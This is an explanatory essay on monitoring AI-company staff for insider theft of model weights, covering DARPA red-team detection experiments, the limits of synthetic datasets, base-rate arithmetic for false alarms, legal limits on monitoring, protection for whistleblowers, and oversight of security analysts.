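Under the SL5 Task Force's scheme, 13 months can pass between background checks on a custodian. Companies monitor staff in the meantime to notice changes sooner. Monitoring software records what employees do on company systems, compares it with a pattern it treats as normal, and alerts the security team to large differences. In published experiments, it has often found most of the simulated thieves. But when thieves are as rare as in a real company, it flags far more honest employees than dishonest ones.

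### From a log entry to a human decision

Company computers log when employees sign in, which files they open, what they print, and what they upload or copy to removable drives. Badge readers record which doors they use. US agencies also collect information that these logs don't contain. ODNI's guidance for their insider threat programmes covers records of foreign travel, foreign contacts, finances and security violations, as well as polygraph reports. Analysts review this material in a central hub, separate from the systems they monitor.

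Opening 200 files in a day may be routine for an administrator but very unusual for a recruiter, so monitoring software needs a baseline of normal behavior for each person. A baseline built from an employee's own past reveals sudden changes but misses someone who has been stealing since her first week. Comparing her with colleagues in the same job may catch her, but it can also flag a team's only specialist. Comparing each employee with everyone else on the same day prevents many false alarms when the whole company works late before a launch.

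Suppose an engineer who normally copies two gigabytes a day copies 40 gigabytes at 11 p.m. The software puts her at the top of that day's list, and an analyst checks what she copied and whether a manager had assigned the work. Most such cases should end there. If this one doesn't, the analyst should gather the older logs before anyone questions her. Google's investigator failed to do this before questioning Linwei Ding. A lawyer or someone else outside the security team can then check the evidence before the company does anything that would damage her career.

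### Simulated thieves among 5,500 real employees

DARPA, the US military's research agency, funded one of the few published tests on real records. Commercial software monitored about 5,500 employees of an unnamed company and recorded around 1,000 actions per person per day, including logins, emails, instant messages, printing, web visits and file use. The researchers saw scrambled identifiers instead of names.

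*Detecting Insider Threats in a Real Corporate Database of Computer Usage Activity* (Senator, Goldberg and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment in which a separate red team added invented insiders to two months of a company's computer usage records. The red team, working under Carnegie Mellon University's CERT group, based the insiders on real cases and added their actions to the records of employees with suitable backgrounds. In the main scenario, three colleagues plotted over email and instant messages to steal files and start a new company. The researchers learned who the invented insiders were only after producing their results.

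The red team added 13 insiders in September 2012, who were active on 98 user-days, and six in October, who were active on 44. A user-day is one person's activity on one day. Fewer than one user-day in a thousand was malicious.

The table compares two of the many detectors tested. The general detector looked for combinations of activities that were unusual compared with the same employee's other days, the baseline that worked best. The specialised detector looked for someone leading a group of colleagues in taking files. AUC is the chance that a detector ranks a randomly chosen malicious user-day above a randomly chosen innocent one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

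| Detector and month | AUC | Malicious user-days in its top 50 | In its top 500 | In its top 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General, September | 0.970 | 2 | 3 | 72 of 98 |
| General, October | 0.979 | 2 | 5 | 37 of 44 |
| Specialised, September | 0.806 | 9 | 43 | 48 of 98 |
| Specialised, October | 0.789 | 6 | 12 | 15 of 44 |

An analyst who checked the general detector's top 50 user-days for October would have found two malicious ones and 48 innocent ones, despite the detector's near-perfect AUC. AUC can mislead because innocent days far outnumber malicious ones. A detector that ranks a malicious day above 98 per cent of 130,000 innocent days still ranks 2,600 innocent days above the malicious one.

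The specialised detector had a much lower AUC but put more malicious days among those an analyst would check, partly because its designers had expected a plot very like the one the red team chose. It also ignored 33 of September's 98 malicious days because they did not fit its assumptions. A company cannot know which method a thief will use, so it needs general detectors as well.

One good lead may expose a whole group, so analysts don't have to find every malicious day. In October, at least one of four detectors that scored people by the month ranked a member of each plot about 30th among all employees. An analyst who investigated that person could have followed the messages to the others. But reviewing the top 31 names from all four detectors could have meant investigating up to 124 people that month.

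*Insider Threat Detection in PRODIGAL*, by Goldberg, Young and colleagues, describes how the team continued to use the prototype to test other methods. Over 16 months of records, a combination of detectors performed within five per cent of the best individual ones, which the researchers could identify only afterwards. Combining detectors therefore reduces the risk of choosing a poor one.

The thieves in these tests were still invented, and the main results come from a few variations of one scenario. Senator and colleagues also assumed that every real employee was honest, so detecting a real thief would have counted as a false alarm. They called the results encouraging but said the system was not yet ready for deployment.

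### Why detectors do better on invented companies

Few companies will share such records, so most researchers test their detectors on the CERT dataset, which Carnegie Mellon created by simulating a company's staff. *Insight-LLM* (2025) reports that two widely used versions have 70 malicious employees out of 1,000 and 99 out of 2,000. That is 5 to 7 per cent of the staff, compared with about 0.2 per cent in the DARPA records.

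Some tests raise the share of malicious users much further. Elbasheer and Akinfaderin (2025), in *User-Based Sequential Modeling with Transformer Encoders for Insider Threat Detection*, trained a model on innocent activity and treated any activity it reproduced poorly as suspicious. In a test where 174 of the 384 users were malicious, it classified 96.6 per cent of users correctly and wrongly flagged 5.7 per cent of the honest ones. When only five of 125 users were malicious, the model still caught all five, but only 33 to 42 per cent of its alarms were correct.

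In the experiments, arranging the records by person mattered more than using the most sophisticated model. With records arranged this way, a simpler model wrongly flagged as few as 1.4 per cent of honest users in the larger test.

A detector can also have a good overall score and still fail on one type of attack. *Signal Decomposition Reveals Structure in Insider Threat Detection under Sparse Temporal Data* (Beadles and Cain, 2026) reports an AUC of 0.98 for an attack lasting about a day and a half, but only about 23 per cent of the alerts for it were right. Precision improved greatly when they built a separate model for short attacks. A real company does not know how long a theft will last, though it could run several models side by side. Beadles and Cain also chose some settings by checking which worked best on the test data, so their model would probably do worse on new records. They warn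 against treating synthetic data as a direct substitute for real deployment.

The content of the CERT records is also unrealistic. For *Chimera* (Yu, Ma and colleagues, 2025), five security experts rated log entries for realism on a scale from 1 to 5. The CERT entries averaged 1.78, while records from a competition between student teams averaged 4.25. The experts mainly complained that the content of the CERT entries was random and almost meaningless.

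Yu and colleagues took four detectors that had done well on CERT data and tried them on three new simulated organisations, where language models played the employees. Three of the four flagged every record, innocent or not. This suggests that the detectors had learned patterns peculiar to the CERT data. The new records are also synthetic, so the test cannot show how the detectors would perform in a real company.

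Language models can read logs without this kind of training, but they vary widely in how many false alarms they raise. *OrgForge-IT* (Flynt, 2026) tested ten models on 51 days of records from another simulated company. Some models that were equally accurate in their final verdicts differed about a hundredfold in false alarms at the first stage. In one attack, an insider phoned a colleague and then logged in to the colleague's account. The weaker models detected the attack but attributed it to the colleague, so an analyst who trusted them would have investigated the victim. The simulated company had only three insiders, too few to rank the models reliably.

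### Two thieves among 2,000 people

Even a detector that keeps its accuracy in a real company has the polygraph's problem with rare offenders. Take a company of 2,000 people, two of them thieves. Over a year, its monitoring system catches 95 per cent of thieves and wrongly flags 1 per cent of everyone else:

- true alarms: 2 × 0.95 = 1.9
- false alarms: 1,998 × 0.01 = about 20.

Only about 9 per cent of the alarms, or roughly one in 11, are right. In general, the share of alarms that are right is

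dπ / (dπ + f(1 − π))

where π is the share of employees who are thieves, d is the chance of catching a thief, and f is the chance of flagging an honest employee. Raising d to 100 per cent hardly changes the result, which goes from 8.7 to 9.1 per cent. Cutting f to 0.1 per cent raises it to about 49 per cent. With the rates from Elbasheer and Akinfaderin's larger test, the company would get 114 false alarms and two true ones, so about one alarm in 58 would be right.

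Twenty false alarms a year are acceptable if each leads to a quiet check of the logs, but not if each leads to a suspension.

Wrongly flagging only 1 per cent of honest staff a year is also hard to achieve. Software that scores everyone on each working day has about 250 chances a year to be wrong about each person. To stay within that rate, it can wrongly flag only about one user-day in 25,000. If it wrongly flagged 1 per cent of user-days, the analysts would have 20 false alarms every day.

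Companies rarely publish results from detection systems in real use. In *Facade* (2024), Google describes a system that protects its documents, databases and internal services by looking for unusual access, based on who has used a resource before and how an employee's peers behave. Google claims an extremely low false-positive rate, but it was assessing its own system. Ding's files related to his job, so a system like this might not have flagged his access to them.

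*ADR* (2026) reports more detailed results from a company that monitors AI agents rather than staff. Of the alerts that reached human analysts, 49 per cent were false, often because an agent was working on a large, complex codebase. Another 17 per cent detected real attack techniques used without malice, mainly by the company's own security testers. The remaining 34 per cent were genuine problems, most often an exposed password or key. That is much better than one in 11, probably partly because careless exposure of passwords is far more common than deliberate theft.

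### Fewer people and fewer permitted actions

If the company monitored only the 100 people who work in an inner zone, it would get about one false alarm a year instead of 20. But if the error rates were the same and thieves were just as rare in this group, still only one alarm in 11 would be right. Alarms become more reliable when the company also limits what people in the zone can do.

An office worker may have many good reasons to copy a large file, so the software has to estimate whether a particular copy is suspicious. In Thiergart and colleagues' design, a Weight Enclave allows only tested and signed code. An attempt by anyone to run other code breaks a rule, so the software can detect it without a baseline. If this reduced the yearly false-alarm rate to 0.1 per cent, a zone of 100 people would produce about one alarm every five years, and about half of them would be correct.

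Honest staff would still cause some alarms, for example by submitting an old version of a program whose approval had expired, but there would be few enough for the company to investigate each one thoroughly. Thieves may also be more common in the inner zone than elsewhere, because spies try to recruit people with access. A larger share of alarms would then be correct, but only because the company had more thieves.

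Narrow rules cannot catch a theft that looks like part of the job. Suppose an administrator has to copy the weights onto four encrypted drives for a new data centre. He makes a fifth copy, records its drive as faulty and takes it home. The logs show an authorised person doing approved work at the expected time. The company would discover the theft only if someone else had to count the drives and see the faulty one destroyed.

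The system may also catch careful insiders less often than the company assumed. If it catches only one in ten, the two thieves in the larger company produce an average of 0.2 true alarms a year, and the same 20 false ones. About one alarm in 100 is then true, and analysts may reasonably start to assume that every alarm is false.

### What monitoring does to staff

In the deterrence model described earlier, a thief responds to his own estimate of the chance of capture, so monitoring can prevent thefts that it would not have detected. In *Cleaning House* (2015), Pierce, Snow and McAfee studied 392 restaurants that installed software to detect theft by staff. Theft fell and sales rose, mainly because existing employees changed their behaviour rather than because dishonest ones left. Restaurant theft is frequent and usually small, so monitoring could have a weaker effect on someone planning a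 single very large theft.

Monitoring can also make behaviour worse. In an experiment for *Stripped of Agency*, Thiel and colleagues told some participants that they would be watched, and those participants were more likely to cheat. The researchers attribute this to people feeling less responsible for what they do when they feel watched. They found that fair treatment reduced the problem.

Because honest employees greatly outnumber thieves, monitoring can create more thieves than it deters even if it drives only a small fraction of honest employees to steal. If monitoring deters one of the two thieves in the company of 2,000 but makes one honest employee in 1,000 angry enough to steal, the company ends up with three thieves instead of two. These numbers are invented, but the risk they illustrate is a good reason to monitor a few sensitive systems closely and leave employees' ordinary work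 alone.

Privacy and labour laws limit how employers can monitor staff. US employers may generally monitor their own systems, though New York requires them to tell new staff in writing. Federal labour law also restricts spying on workers who are organising a union. In the European Union, monitoring must be proportionate to its purpose, and a German works council normally has a say over software that can track employees' behaviour. In 2017 the European Court of Human Rights ruled for a Romanian employee whose company had read his messages, partly because the national courts had not established whether the company had properly warned him beforehand.

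A company can avoid many of these problems by telling staff what it records, leaving personal devices and accounts unmonitored, and deleting old records. ODNI's guidance also includes rules on anonymising, retaining and disposing of personal information.

Carnegie Mellon's researchers also recommend reducing employees' motivation to steal. In *The Critical Role of Positive Incentives for Reducing Insider Threats* (2016), a team at the university's Software Engineering Institute argued that managers should help employees feel engaged in their work, connected to colleagues and supported by the organisation. In practice this could mean handling complaints fairly, or helping an employee with debts before a recruiter offers to pay them off. The team described its research as exploratory and presented these measures as a complement to security controls.

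Support of this kind would do little against an agent a state had placed in the company. It is more useful for an employee with a growing grievance, or one who is being threatened and deciding whether to tell anyone. It may also encourage colleagues to speak up, which some members of Jack Teixeira's unit were afraid to do.

### Telling a whistleblower from a thief

An employee collecting evidence of wrongdoing may, like a thief, open documents outside her usual work, copy some of them and contact outsiders. If a company treats all such behavior as theft, staff will be afraid to report dangers internally and may go to the press instead, with more documents than they need.

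California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to give employees who work on catastrophic risks an anonymous way to report them internally, and forbids retaliation. Federal trade-secret law protects a person who discloses a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation of the law.

An anonymous channel is of little use if the security team can see who logged in to it. To prevent this, the company can have an outside organisation run the channel and let employees use it from their own devices. The company can still apply its limits on outgoing data to whistleblowers, because they can report a danger with a few documents and don't need to take the weights.

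Some disputes will remain hard to settle. OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner in 2024 over an alleged leak. He linked this to a security memo he had shared with board members, but the company denied that his concerns had led to his dismissal. Staff are more likely to trust the outcome of such a dispute if someone independent of both management and the security team reviews the evidence.

### Watching the security team

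A dishonest security analyst is an especially dangerous insider because analysts can read records about their colleagues and know what sets off an alarm. Robert Hanssen, a spy inside the FBI, searched the bureau's case files for his own name to find out whether it suspected him.

Under ODNI's controls, only a small group of privileged users can access audit records, and read-only access prevents the people who examine the logs from changing them. Agencies also back up the records on physically separate systems. The guidance assumes that nobody can reach the insider threat systems wirelessly or from outside the local network.

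An AI company could also require analysts to give a reason before they open a colleague's records, and have a separate team review those searches. The reviewers should not report to the head of security, who may prefer not to hear about misuse. This team could also test the analysts by adding simulated thefts to the logs, as DARPA's red team did. The company could then measure its own detection and false-alarm rates by counting how many of the simulated thefts the analysts found and how many innocent people they investigated.
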